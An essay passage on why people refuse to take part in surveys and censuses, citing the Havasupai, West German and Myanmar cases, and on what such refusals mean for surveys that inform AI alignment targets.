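Past misuse by researchers is one reason to refuse to take part. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood for research on diabetes. Researchers at Arizona State University also used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins, and the university settled the resulting lawsuits in 2010. Survey respondents could have a similar complaint if they answered questions for social scientists and a company later trained a model on their answers.

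Other people distrust the state or reject the categories it offers. In West Germany, many people planned to boycott the 1983 census because they feared surveillance. The Constitutional Court halted it and later recognised a right to control one's personal data. In Myanmar's 2014 census, officials would not record anyone as Rohingya, and many Rohingya refused to be listed as Bengali. Calling their absence from the census a refusal would blame people whom the state had excluded.

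If people could have taken part in a survey on acceptable terms and chose not to, a developer does not wrong them by leaving them out, although the alignment target may still be inaccurate. Simulating their answers would be harder to defend, because it would attribute opinions to people who had declined to give any. Asking what terms they would accept is more respectful. San groups in South Africa published such terms in 2017, in a code of research ethics that requires researchers to seek the community's approval.

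However, leaders who refuse on a community's behalf may silence women or young people who would like to answer. Interviewing these people against the leaders' wishes could endanger them, so their absence can be unfair even when the survey team is right to stay away.
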